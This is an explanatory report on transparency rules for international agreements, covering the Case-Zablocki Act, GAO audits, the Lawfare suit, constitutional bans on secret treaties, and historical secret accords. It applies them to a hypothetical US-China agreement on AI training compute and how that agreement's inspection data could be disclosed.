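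The Act requires officials to write down the substance of an oral international agreement so that they can report and publish it. It has no such rule for oral non-binding understandings, and the State Department's regulations do not mention them. The definition of a qualifying instrument might be broad enough to include them. But the Congressional Research Service notes that, under some Supreme Court decisions, a court might conclude that Congress omitted the rule deliberately, since it included one for binding agreements.

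As a result, a president who made a binding promise by telephone would have to give Congress a written version, but might not have to do so for a non-binding promise. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions could be exempt for this reason, and also under the defence exclusion. Officials told GAO that US agencies do not make oral international agreements, so the written-record rule may have little use for binding promises, where it clearly applies. Congress could extend the rule to non-binding understandings, but leaders might then describe future ones as conversations in which nobody agreed to anything.

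### The record of compliance

Researchers have had to use the Freedom of Information Act to find out how well the original Case-Zablocki Act worked. For *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) obtained thousands of the background statements that the State Department sent to Congress with agreements between 1989 and 2017, compared them with other databases, and interviewed people familiar with the process. Reports were late and incomplete, and the department left most executive agreements unpublished, as Bradley (2024) notes in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*. The department's claims of legal authority were often debatable and sometimes very doubtful. Hundreds of agreements never reached Congress, according to Anderson (2026) in *Why We're Suing the State Department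 Over International Agreements*.

The 2022 amendment required regular audits, and GAO published the first in June 2026. Between October 2023 and March 2025, the State Department reported 311 agreements and qualifying instruments to Congress. It reported 90 of them (29%) late at one or both stages, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. One agreement concluded on 4 November 2024 reached Congress only at the end of March 2025. Officials blamed slow post, missing translations, administrative errors and agencies that sent texts late.

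From a sample of 156 texts, GAO estimated that the department had published 86% of the texts that the Act required it to publish, but only 53% on time. The on-time rate was 78% for non-binding instruments and 38% for binding agreements. The texts and their legal authorities were on four web pages, with no search function covering them all. A reader who did not know when the department had published a non-binding instrument would have to open dozens of files to find it.

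GAO made seven recommendations. The department accepted five of them:

- track how promptly agencies submit their texts
- review those records regularly and deal with delays
- collect the legal authority for each non-binding instrument
- give staff a way to report suspected violations, which the law had required by September 2023
- make the website easier to search

The State Department replied that it already had written procedures for publishing agreements on time, but GAO found that the department's regulations were no substitute for such procedures. The department also rejected a recommendation to periodically ask agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything, which it considered unreasonable, although this would do the most to uncover missing agreements. GAO examined only the unclassified agreements that agencies had given the State Department, so its figures measure how late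 the reports were but don't show how many agreements went unreported.

### The Lawfare suit

The Act does not expressly let anyone sue over a missing text, and under the State Department's regulations a breach creates no right to sue and does not invalidate the agreement. The Lawfare Institute, which publishes the journal Lawfare, sued anyway in March 2026. It relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets people challenge federal agencies' actions and failures to act.

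According to the complaint, the department stopped posting agreements in July 2025, when it was cutting staff, and resumed only sporadically. When the suit began, its website did not have the text of any binding agreement that had taken effect since June 2025. The missing texts included a minerals agreement with Ukraine and deals with Costa Rica and Panama on accepting deported people. Anderson, Lawfare's general counsel, doubts that civil servants were acting in bad faith and suspects that the staff cuts were partly to blame.

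On 31 August 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg allowed most of *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026, published by Law.co) to proceed. He held that Lawfare could sue because the department had allegedly denied it information that a statute entitled the public to see, and that a court could review the failure to publish a particular agreement by a fixed deadline. The department had suggested that other agencies might not have handed over the texts, but he replied that the Act makes the State Department responsible for publishing them.

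The judge dismissed the claim that the department had adopted a general policy of ignoring the Act, because the complaint did not contain enough facts to support it. The ruling does not require the department to publish anything yet. At this stage the judge had to assume that Lawfare's allegations were true, and he decided only that they were plausible.

If other courts follow this reasoning, a news organisation could sue for an overdue agreement on AI, but only if it knew the agreement existed. Lawfare could list the missing texts because officials or journalists had already described them. It could not have listed a side agreement that had never leaked. The ruling also depends on the public's right to the information, so it would not help someone seeking a text exempt from publication. According to the Congressional Research Service, some other courts also require plaintiffs to show that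 the missing information caused them further harm.

### The example agreement under the Act

Suppose that American and Chinese officials sign the example agreement on 10 March 2027. The latest dates for disclosure would depend on its form:

| Form | Congressional leaders and foreign affairs committees | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement that takes effect on 1 September 2027 | 30 April 2027 | 30 December 2027 |
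| Memorandum that takes effect on signature | 30 April 2027 | 8 July 2027 |
| Non-binding Defense Department arrangement | No duty under the Act | No duty under the Act |

For the binding version, the department or agency that concluded the agreement would have 15 days to send the text to the State Department. Congress would then have at least four months before the agreement took effect, enough time to hold hearings or attach conditions to funding. The public might not see the text until the end of the year, because the 120 days for publication begin when the agreement takes effect. But if the president sought the Senate's approval, the Senate would normally publish the text before voting. A classified annex would go to Congress separately and, if the law is read literally, could keep the rest of the agreement off the State Department's website.

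The memorandum would easily count as significant, because it would need new legislation and change relations with China. The deadline for publishing it would fall almost six months before the deadline for the binding version, because it would take effect sooner. But Congress would have less chance to influence it, since the two governments could have been exchanging declarations for seven weeks before Congress received the text. If the text were late by the average delay that GAO found among late reports, that period would be about four months.

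Disclosure to Congress would also depend on how officials classified the memorandum. The agency that negotiates a non-binding instrument first decides whether it is significant, and a senior State Department official then approves the list for Congress. If they left the memorandum out, a committee's chair or ranking member could demand it, unless the defence and intelligence exclusion applied.

The Pentagon and China's defence ministry could agree to notify each other of military training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the agreement were binding, Congress would receive it by 30 April. If each side only stated that it "intends to" give notice, the Act would not require anyone to report the arrangement or allow the foreign affairs committees to demand the text. If the armed services committees learned that the text existed, they could ask for it under their own oversight powers.

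## Secret agreements and the constitutions that forbid them

A secret agreement is one whose existence or text governments withhold from the public, and sometimes from the legislature. A few constitutions ban them, but most bans are narrower than they sound. A ban's effect depends on what the government is hiding and whether anyone who finds out can act on it.

### What a government can hide

A government can hide an entire agreement. In 1927 Britain and Italy put an understanding about the Red Sea in writing. Ten years later the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that Britain wanted no great power to establish itself on the sea's eastern shore. *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (Donaldson 2017), a history based partly on foreign ministry archives, reports that officials still did not admit that written terms existed. Members of Parliament knew the policy but did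 not know that Britain had agreed it with Italy.

A government can also admit that an agreement exists but withhold its text. In September 1920 France and Belgium made a military accord. They registered the letters approving it with the League of Nations, but not the accord itself. Because legislators knew the accord existed, they could ask about it, and British members of Parliament soon did.

A public agreement with secret clauses is more misleading than an entirely secret one, because readers think they have seen everything. In August 1939 Britain and Poland published a promise to help each other if a "European power" attacked. A secret protocol specified that "European power" meant Germany. This mattered three weeks later, when the Soviet Union invaded Poland from the east and Britain did not treat the invasion as a reason for war. Britain published the protocol in 1945.

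Finally, a government can show a text to some or all legislators and nobody else. In September 2014 the Dutch foreign minister sent the lower house a list of the letters that had notified parliament of secret treaties. Only members could read the list, at the house's information desk.

A treaty can bind its parties under international law even if they keep it secret and never register it. A secret agreement can also change the meaning of a public treaty, because anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of the parties' later agreements about its meaning. If the United States and China secretly agreed that "training run" excluded military computing, the ban on undeclared runs would be narrower than the published text suggested.

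### The demand for open agreements

During the First World War, governments used secret treaties to recruit allies and divide the expected gains. In 1915 Britain, France and Russia promised Italy Austrian territory if it joined them. The next year the Sykes-Picot Agreement divided much of the Ottoman Empire into British and French zones. The Bolsheviks found the Russian copies after taking power in 1917 and published them. Sam Halabi writes in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, that many people in the Middle East still cite Sykes-Picot as evidence of hidden motives behind Western interventions.

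In January 1918, President Woodrow Wilson made "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" the first of his Fourteen Points. He later explained that he objected to secret agreements, not to private negotiations. At the Paris peace conference, according to Donaldson, Wilson himself contributed the League Covenant's penalty for failing to register a treaty.

Registration became routine for ordinary treaties, with 128 submitted in 1921 and 350 in 1926. Military promises were harder to bring into the open. In 1930 a British member of Parliament, naming the Franco-Belgian accord and two other alliances, asked the government to have the League seek a court opinion on whether registered treaties had to be published in full to be valid. The foreign secretary refused (Hansard, 1930).

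### What the constitutional bans do

Under Article 76 of Spain's republican constitution, the Cortes Constituyentes' *Constitución de 1931* (1931), secret treaties and the secret clauses of any treaty "no obligarán a la Nación" (shall not bind the nation). The same article required the Cortes, Spain's parliament, to approve political and commercial treaties and any that burdened citizens or needed legislation. The ban therefore mattered most for agreements outside those groups, and for secret clauses attached to a treaty that the Cortes had approved without knowing about them.

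Article 76 denied legal force to a secret treaty but did not expressly forbid signing one. Other articles made ministers personally liable, under civil and criminal law, for breaching the constitution. Prosecuting the president required the votes of three-fifths of all deputies, and if the constitutional court then refused to hear the case, parliament was dissolved. Few deputies would have risked their seats over a document they had only heard rumours about. After the Republic fell in 1939, General Franco's government was free to accept the secret annexes to the 1953 bases agreement with the United States.

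Other constitutions have dealt with secrecy in quite different ways:

| Constitution | Rule | What happens to a secret text |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1931, Article 76 | Secret treaties and clauses do not bind the nation | It has no legal force |
| Luxembourg, Article 37 as amended in 1919 | "Les traités secrets sont abolis" (secret treaties are abolished) | It is forbidden |
| Belgium, 1831, Article 68 | Secret articles may not be "destructifs" of the public ones | It is allowed if it is consistent with the public text |
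| Norway, 1814, Article 75 | Parliament sees treaties except for secret articles, which may not conflict with the public ones | It is allowed if consistent, and parliament need not see it |
| Greece, 1975, Article 36 (in force) | Secret articles may never overturn the public ones | It is allowed if consistent |
| Bahrain, 2002, Article 37 (in force) | No "secret clauses which conflict with those openly declared" | It is allowed if consistent |
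| Bangladesh, Article 145A (in force) | Treaties on national security go to a secret session of parliament | Legislators see it, but the public does not |

The older Belgian and Norwegian clauses regulated secret articles but did not ban them. Belgium's king had to tell parliament about an alliance only when the interest and security of the state allowed, so the constitution did not prevent Belgium from keeping its 1920 accord with France secret. France had a similar rule from 1875, and before the First World War its deputies voted 372 to 146 against a proposal to change it. Norway has since removed its exception for secret articles. Belgium dropped its clause in 1993 and now requires parliament's assent before any treaty takes effect.

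Most of the rules now in force follow the old Belgian model. Jordan, Kuwait and Qatar have clauses much like Bahrain's. These clauses prevent a government from publishing one promise and secretly making the opposite one. They do not cover a treaty that is entirely secret, because it has no public articles to contradict. Partial conflicts are also hard to judge. The Anglo-Polish protocol narrowed the public promise without cancelling it, and lawyers could dispute whether it "overturned" anything.

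Bangladesh's rule should be the easiest to obey because it only requires disclosure to legislators. But The Daily Star complained in an editorial, *International treaties not placed in JS!*, that no treaty had gone before parliament since 1979.

Even a Spanish-style ban would probably not release a country from a secret treaty, because the breach would have to be manifest to the other side. A partner that had insisted on secrecy could hardly deny knowing that the treaty was secret, but it could rely on *Cameroon v Nigeria* to argue that it had not known of the ban.

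### The Dutch exception

The Netherlands allows secret treaties by statute. Under Article 7(d) of the approval act, printed in Staatsblad's *Rijkswet goedkeuring en bekendmaking verdragen* (1994), a treaty does not need parliament's approval if, in exceptional and compelling cases, the interest of the Kingdom makes secrecy strictly necessary. The act attaches these conditions:

- The treaty may not depart from the constitution.
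- It must let the Netherlands leave within a reasonable time, unless the Kingdom's interest clearly requires otherwise.
- The government must tell parliament about it in confidence, with the same exception.
- Once the treaty is no longer secret, the government must submit it for approval as soon as possible. If parliament refuses, the government must end the treaty as soon as it legally can.

The government can exempt itself from two of these conditions, so it could lawfully keep a treaty that has no exit clause and that parliament has never heard of. The act also lets the government leave a treaty off the regular list of current negotiations if the talks themselves have to stay secret.

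In July 2014 three members of parliament asked how often governments had used Article 7(d) or its equivalent since the Second World War. The foreign minister's reply, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Knops en Omtzigt (beiden CDA) en Sjoerdsma (D66)* (2014), gave no number. He wrote that since 1945 governments had always informed parliament in writing, except where doing so was against the Kingdom's interest. He later sent the Tweede Kamer the list that only members could read, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exception is rare. Members can find out more, but a list of letters to parliament would not include a treaty that the government had decided not to mention.

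Article 20 of the Dutch act also lets the foreign minister notify particular people of a treaty instead of publishing it, and this counts as publication for them if the notice says so. The government could use this unusual power in an agreement that regulates companies. It could give one data centre's operator a confidential rule that nobody else could read, including the operator's competitors, its customers and most of its staff.

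### Japan and American nuclear weapons

Article 73 of Japan's constitution requires the Diet, the country's parliament, to approve treaties before or, depending on circumstances, after the cabinet concludes them, but the constitution does not ban secret treaties. When Japan and the United States revised their security treaty in January 1960, they agreed in published notes that the United States would consult Japan before making major changes to the equipment of its forces there. The public took such changes to include bringing in nuclear weapons. An unpublished record of discussion, initialled the same month, stated that consultation would not affect existing procedures for the entry of American ships and aircraft.

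The United States understood this to mean that warships carrying nuclear weapons could call at Japanese ports without consultation. Japanese officials knew of this interpretation by 1963 and did not challenge it. From 1967 the government had a public policy of not possessing or making nuclear weapons or allowing them into Japan. For decades ministers assured the Diet that no nuclear-armed ships could be visiting, because the United States had never asked for consultation.

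A second understanding concerned Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the war. In November 1969 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato and President Richard Nixon signed a secret minute committing Japan to agree without delay if the United States needed to bring nuclear weapons back to the island in an emergency. Sato kept his copy at home, where his family found it after his death.

In 2009, an election ended decades of almost unbroken rule by Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, and the new government ordered an investigation. An expert panel reported in March 2010, though some important documents were missing. It called the arrangement on port visits a secret agreement in a broad sense, because the two governments had reached it tacitly and had avoided resolving their different interpretations. It was less sure that the Okinawa minute qualified, because it found no sign that Sato had passed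 the promise on to his successors.

No one was punished for making these agreements or for misleading the Diet about them, but the courts convicted a newspaper reporter, Takichi Nishiyama, for obtaining secret cables about the cost of Okinawa's return. He and others later sued for documents on the Okinawa dealings. A Tokyo court ordered the documents released in 2010, but a higher court reversed the order because the state probably no longer had them, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 2014.

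A ban like Spain's would have achieved little here. The arrangement on port visits worked because Japan kept quiet when the ships arrived, so nobody had to enforce a legal duty. A rule against contradicting the public text would have been more useful, because the hidden record gave the published notes a meaning that ministers denied. But a judge could have applied that rule only after seeing the record, and by the time the record became public, the United States had long since removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships.

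### France's defence agreements in Africa

France signed defence agreements with several of its former African colonies, mostly in the early 1960s. It published some of the texts and kept others secret. Some secret provisions let African presidents request French troops against unrest at home as well as foreign attacks. In February 1964 French soldiers reversed a coup in Gabon and restored President Léon M'ba, and France cited its defence agreement with Gabon as justification.

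The 1958 constitution did not forbid this. Defence agreements are not on Article 53's list of treaties that need parliament's approval. Article 55's penalty for not publishing a treaty hardly matters for an agreement that sends soldiers abroad, because the president can order them to go without relying on the treaty in court. French courts also generally decline to review acts of foreign policy.

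The secrecy ended because President Nicolas Sarkozy changed the policy. In February 2008 he told South Africa's parliament that France would renegotiate its defence agreements, publish them in full and involve the French parliament. Between 2009 and 2012 France signed new agreements with eight African countries, including Gabon, Cameroon and Senegal, and submitted them for parliamentary approval. The new agreements no longer provided for French help with internal order. As in Japan, nobody faced a penalty for the earlier secrecy.

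In July 2008 France also amended its constitution so that the government must inform parliament within three days of sending troops abroad and seek its approval if the operation lasts more than four months. This rule applies whether or not a secret promise led to the operation. It is easier to enforce than a ban on secret treaties because a deployment is much harder to conceal than a document.

### The case against secrecy, and Deeks's reply

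The argument for banning secret agreements can be set out as follows:

1. Legislators and voters should be able to control the commitments their government makes for the state.
2. They cannot control a commitment they do not know about.
3. Governments mostly hide commitments that would not survive scrutiny.
4. The harm these commitments do outweighs the good done by the few defensible ones.
5. Governments should therefore not make secret agreements, and the law should give them no effect.

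In *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (2017), the American law professor Ashley Deeks mainly disputes the claim about what governments hide. She estimates that the United States makes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year and probably many more non-binding ones. The commitments that have come to light concern intelligence, military cooperation, nuclear weapons, limits on the use of conventional weapons, and economic matters. She considers most of them consistent with the UN Charter, at least as the United States has traditionally interpreted it. Some restrain their parties, for example by requiring buyers of American weapons to follow the law of armed conflict when using them.

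Deeks gives several reasons for secrecy. Publishing an agreement may defeat its purpose, as when two states agree to share intelligence from a classified source. Nuclear rivals may be willing to discuss the number and type of their weapons only in secret. A partner government may fear looking weak. Donaldson describes an early example, the understanding under which Japan limited emigration to the United States from 1907. The United States had wanted a treaty approved by the Senate, but Japan's government would have faced criticism at home for giving up rights, so the two governments set out the terms in a long series of diplomatic letters. Deeks is more troubled by secrecy that lets governments avoid public opposition or make commitments of doubtful legality.

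As she acknowledges, her evidence excludes agreements that are still secret. Scandalous agreements are probably more likely to leak, which would make the known ones look worse than the rest, but governments may also choose to declassify the more respectable ones. Her standard is also fairly lenient. A secret agreement on drone strikes might satisfy the American reading of the Charter even if voters in either country would have rejected it. The Japanese arrangement did not violate the Charter, but it deprived the Diet of a say on one of the most disputed questions in Japanese politics.

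In *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers*, Deeks considers why governments would obey international law in agreements they expect to keep secret. She largely credits government lawyers, who usually draft the texts and are trained to keep their clients within the law. She also points to officials' fear of leaks. That fear partly supports her opponents, because it implies that secret agreements comply better when officials doubt they will stay secret. She accepts that there are exceptions, including the 1956 Protocol of Sèvres, in which Britain, France and Israel secretly planned an attack on Egypt. Its drafters presumably had access to lawyers, so such access doesn't always keep an agreement within the law.

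Donaldson's history shows that liberal democracies went on making secret treaties after they had accepted that treaties should be public. France and Britain put acceptable terms in a public document and the rest in "technical" papers, or left it unclear whether a text was binding. They still expected their partners to keep these promises. In 1921 the French government insisted that Poland carry out clauses of their unpublished military accord "strictly and without delay". If a ban covers only treaties, officials therefore have a reason to call the same promise something else.

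Neither scholar's work removes the democratic objection to hiding an agreement's existence. Deeks's best examples require much less secrecy than that. Legislators can know that two countries share intelligence, and what each has promised, without knowing the source of the intelligence. They can likewise know about a weapons agreement without knowing most details of the weapons.

### Secrecy in the example agreement

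The United States and China could not hide the existence of the example agreement for long, because companies would have to keep records under a national law, cloud providers would need instructions, and foreign inspectors would arrive at data centres. Secrecy would also make the agreement harder to carry out. In 1930 Britain and Persia exchanged notes about a British naval facility on Henjam island. British officials thought it vital to publish the notes, even though publication meant a loss of face for the Persian government, because local officials might otherwise cause difficulties. A site manager in Virginia or Guizhou would have at least as much reason to turn away inspectors who relied on an unpublished agreement.

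The main text would need to be public for the same reasons. Publishing the threshold might help a company stay just below it, but companies would have to know it anyway to obey.

Some information, such as the layout of a military data centre or the exact position of a sensor, would have to stay secret and would probably go into a confidential annex. The safest drafting would put every promise in the public text and only facts in the annex. For example, a public clause could require each government to give the secretariat a list of its sites, and could state that the list is confidential. The duty to supply the list would bind even under Spain's 1931 constitution, because the duty itself would not be secret.

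A hidden exemption would be far more damaging. Suppose the published text covered all runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but a secret letter excluded three military data centres in each country. Either country could then train models of any size there without declaring the runs. Neither government would be deceiving the other, so international law would give the letter effect. The two governments would, however, be misleading the legislators who had approved the agreement and the other countries that relied on it. The Greek and Bahraini rules target this kind of clause, although a government might claim that the letter only clarified the public text.

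Selected legislators could guard against this if they saw the annex and every side letter. They could tell their colleagues whether the secret papers contained any promise or exemption missing from the public text, without disclosing any locations. They would still depend on the executive to hand over everything. In 1920, according to Donaldson, the League's secretariat suggested that states registering a treaty should add a statement that "this text represents the full contents of the Treaty or Engagement". The United States and China could put a similar statement in the agreement itself and list the annexes by title. Officials could still write a secret letter, but they would then have signed a false statement. A legislature that discovered the letter would not have to argue about whether anyone had misled it.

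## What a verified agreement can disclose and what it must protect

Most of the sensitive information under the example agreement would be in the declarations, chip registers and inspection reports that the two governments exchanged afterwards, rather than in the agreement's text. Each government would share information to reassure its rival and promise to keep what it received confidential. A legislature checking whether the agreement was working would ask for much the same information.

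### Why inspection reveals secrets

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them both money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this is because the access a state needs to check its rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley applies this explanation to AI in War on the Rocks.

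According to this argument, an agreement is possible only if the least access one state needs to detect cheating in time is no greater than the most the other can allow without becoming easier to attack. This must be true of each state's access to the other.

One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where UN inspectors looking for banned weapons had to visit the security organisations that also protected Saddam Hussein. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those organisations. Iraq had reason to resist the inspectors even at sites where it was hiding no weapons.

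The problem is worst when a state cannot see enough from outside and its rival does banned and permitted work in the same building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places AI between the two. A cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial plant, but it may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at once. An inspector who checks the size of one training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

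### Daley's argument that the problems compound

Daley's main claim is that in AI, each improvement in verification technology can make another problem worse. Remote sensors should help by replacing visiting inspectors, but software that spots a hidden training run in a stream of data can also extract other secrets from it. A series of confirmations that a laboratory's runs were within the rules, even with no other detail, could show how often it experiments. An analyst could combine them with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when its next model is due. Governments also have to consider what a future AI system might infer from data that inspectors stored years earlier.

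If the parties restrict the data to protect their secrets, they are less certain that nobody is cheating. Domestic opponents can then use that doubt to demand more inspection, which would expose more secrets.

No AI agreement has tested this argument, and its political step depends on how much power the opponents have. In the US Senate, 34 members can block a treaty and could hold out for another inspection right, while China's leaders face no comparable group. Opponents can also object that inspection gives away too much. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and prohibits sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the same legislature may raise the minimum inspection an agreement needs because it fears cheating and lower the maximum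 it can allow because it fears spying.

### How arms control treaties divided the information

New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, separated totals from details. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes an extensive database of the numbers, types and locations of the items that the treaty limited. Article VII governed publication:

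- Either government could publish the main totals for both countries.
- Each could publish whatever it liked about its own forces.
- Neither could publish other data about the other's forces unless a joint commission agreed.
- Geographic coordinates, site diagrams and the unique identifiers of individual weapons stayed confidential unless the commission decided otherwise.

In September 2022, the totals published under the New START treaty were 1,420 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,549 for Russia, against a limit of 1,550 each. Anyone could compare these totals with the limit, but only the two governments could check them. Senators had more information than the public when they approved the treaty in December 2010, by 71 votes to 26, because they could read a classified intelligence estimate of how well the United States could monitor compliance. Russia stopped supplying data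 after suspending its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The example agreement would have no equivalent total. It sets no ceiling on training, so a published count of chips or runs would give the public some idea of the scale of AI development but would not show whether either side was hiding a run.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to AI because it covers private industry. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, to ask only for the minimum information it needs. Its staff see confidential material only if their work requires it, and inspectors must take as little as possible from a site. A country may tell inspectors which equipment, documents or areas are sensitive and irrelevant to the visit, and may protect them if it still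 demonstrates compliance. The OPCW may publish general information on how the convention is working if the member states decide to allow it, but it needs a country's express consent to publish details about that country.

The 1998 American law also shows how legislators can see more than the public. It exempts confidential business information obtained under the convention from the Freedom of Information Act, but lets the chair or ranking member of a relevant congressional committee request it in writing. The committee may not pass it on unless the law allows.

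Nuclear safeguards are inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes its safeguards agreement with each country, which sets out the main duties. The working details are in "subsidiary arrangements", which specify how the agency will apply the agreement, including at individual plants, and which it normally keeps confidential. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, from 2015, refers to hundreds of confidential arrangements with member states.

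Details like these can affect whether a state has broken its obligations. In 2003 Iran accepted a new version of one subsidiary arrangement, which required it to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. In 2007 it announced a return to the old version, under which it had to report a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency replied that Iran could not do this alone. Two years later Iran disclosed an enrichment plant it had been building inside a mountain near Qom, and whether it had broken its duty to report the plant depended partly on which version applied. The example agreement has a similar gap. Its phrase "in advance" could mean a year or an hour before a training run, so the public text should state the notice period.

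### The Iran review law

In May 2015, while the United States and other powers were still negotiating with Iran, Congress passed *Public Law 114–17* (2015), the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, to try to prevent important terms from escaping its attention in this way. The president must send Congress any agreement relating to Iran's nuclear programme within five days of reaching it. Congress then normally has 30 days to review it, and the president may not relax statutory sanctions before or during the review.

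The definition of "agreement" is unusually broad. It includes non-binding commitments, annexes, side agreements, implementing materials and "technical or other understandings", whether made before or after the main text.

The Act also requires documents that explain the agreement. The president must certify that it meets American non-proliferation goals. The secretary of state must assess how well the United States could verify Iran's compliance, assuming that Iran would conceal violations by every means the agreement did not expressly prohibit. The assessment is unclassified, with a classified annex. Legislators can use it to judge whether the verification would be good enough, without having to read every inspection procedure.

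The nuclear deal followed on 14 July 2015. The same day, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a "road-map" for settling old questions about whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. The road-map mentioned two separate confidential arrangements, one of them on the Parchin military site. On 19 July the Obama administration sent Congress the deal and its annexes, but not the two arrangements.

Secretary of State John Kerry testified that the administration had not seen the IAEA's agreements with Iran. Wendy Sherman, a lead negotiator, later said she had seen provisional versions, according to *Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial* (2015). Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, told senators in Washington in August that he had a legal duty to protect safeguards information. Bob Corker, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that Amano would not even confirm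 that inspectors could physically enter Parchin. Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, called the meeting helpful but "not a substitute for seeing the document", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IAEA chief fails to reassure US senators on Iran deal*.

In September the U.S. House of Representatives voted 245 to 186 to pass *H. Res. 411* (2015), which declared that the president had not complied with the Act and that the review period had therefore never begun. A resolution of one house could not stop the president, and Congress did not enact a disapproval by the 17 September deadline, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015) records. Sanctions relief began in January 2016.

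The House had the better argument about the Act's wording, which expressly covers side agreements and makes no exception for texts that belong to someone else. But the president could not send documents that the administration did not have. Amano reasonably feared that other countries would stop giving the agency information if he broke its promise to Iran. In December 2015 the agency reported publicly that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. Congress learned this almost three months after its deadline, and the agency kept the two arrangements confidential.

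This partly fits Daley's account. Opponents used an inspection arrangement they had not seen to attack the whole deal, but this did not get inspectors more access to Parchin.

The joint secretariat in the example agreement would have the same conflict if it made confidential arrangements with each government. The two countries could avoid this conflict by agreeing at the start that each may show every arrangement, including those covering the other's sites, to a few legislators bound to secrecy.

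### The memorandum of June 2026

The Act has no expiry date. On 17 June 2026 President Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum intended to end the war that began in February. Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons and promised to leave its nuclear programme unchanged until the two countries reached a final deal. The United States promised immediate waivers for Iranian oil exports.

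Two weeks earlier, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told a House committee that the administration would follow the Act once it reached an agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *اتفاق إيران في مرمى «الكونغرس»*. As a senator, Rubio had been one of the Act's leading supporters. The administration sent Congress the three-page memorandum on 18 June but did not apply the rest of the Act. Vice President JD Vance said that the Justice Department had written an opinion allowing the administration to grant temporary sanctions relief without going to Congress. Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, both former State Department lawyers, noted in *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 1 July 2026) that the administration had not made the opinion public.

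| What the Act requires | The 2015 deal | The 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Main text within five days | Sent on the fifth day | Sent the next day |
| Side agreements and related materials | Two Iran–IAEA arrangements missing | No sign of a reported side letter or of the "gentlemen's agreements" Vance mentioned |
| Secretary of state's verification assessment | Sent | No sign of one |
| President's certification | Sent | Not made by early July |
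| No relief from statutory sanctions during the review | Relief came after the review | Oil licence issued four days after the text reached Congress |

Some Republican senators thought the Act did not apply. Josh Hawley called the memorandum "a template for further negotiations" in Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026). Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), written before the text was public, gives this argument some support by suggesting that a mere promise to negotiate limits on enrichment might fall outside the Act.

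The actual text went further than that. In *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*, published in Executive Functions, Jack Goldsmith points out that Iran promised to take some steps immediately, including keeping its programme unchanged. He thinks the administration's best argument may be that Congress wrote the Act only for the 2015 deal, but finds that the Act's general wording does not support this. Hollis and Kittrie, who disagree about policy towards Iran, also conclude that the Act appears to cover the memorandum. On the public evidence the critics are right, though the Justice Department may have had arguments that nobody outside the government has seen.

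Even a good legal argument may have no one to enforce it. Goldsmith doubted that Congress could muster a veto-proof majority, or that anyone could show the kind of injury needed to sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026), the Treasury issued the oil licence on 22 June and revoked it on 7 July as fighting resumed, and Trump called the memorandum "over" the next day. The 30-day review would have ended on 18 July, so the licence was issued and revoked while the Act should have prevented it.

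The State Department later reported the memorandum to Congress as a non-binding instrument under the Case-Zablocki Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. That law does not require an assessment of verification or a delay before the government acts.

Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* argues for repealing the review Act because its delay of about 35 days could obstruct a deal to end a war. This objection would be weaker for the example agreement, whose inspectors would need months to prepare. Congress would also have more power to enforce a similar law on AI, because the president would need new legislation to admit the inspectors. That legislation could let the president admit them only after Congress had received the side agreements and the verification assessment.

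### A disclosure table for the example agreement

An OPCW handbook (2008) lists two factors for grading confidential information: how much damage disclosure could do to a country or company, and how much advantage it could give to someone else. The table applies both factors to the example agreement. A "cleared committee" is a committee of legislators who, with some of their staff, may read classified material.

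| Information | Public | Cleared committee | Inspectors only | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The number, how to count towards it, and every change | Nothing more | Nothing more | Companies must know the rule to obey it |
| Site lists | Number of sites in each country | Names, owners and locations | Floor plans and sensor positions | Details could help a saboteur or a military planner |
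| Chip counts | Rounded national totals | Exact count for each site | Serial numbers | Site counts show how much computing a country could redirect in a crisis |
| Run declarations | Number of runs, published after a delay | Developer, site, size and dates | Job records | Dates reveal product launches and military schedules |
| Inspection findings | Number of visits, number of open disputes, confirmed breaches | All findings, including ambiguous ones | Raw measurements | A false alarm could wreck the agreement, but total secrecy could hide a breach |
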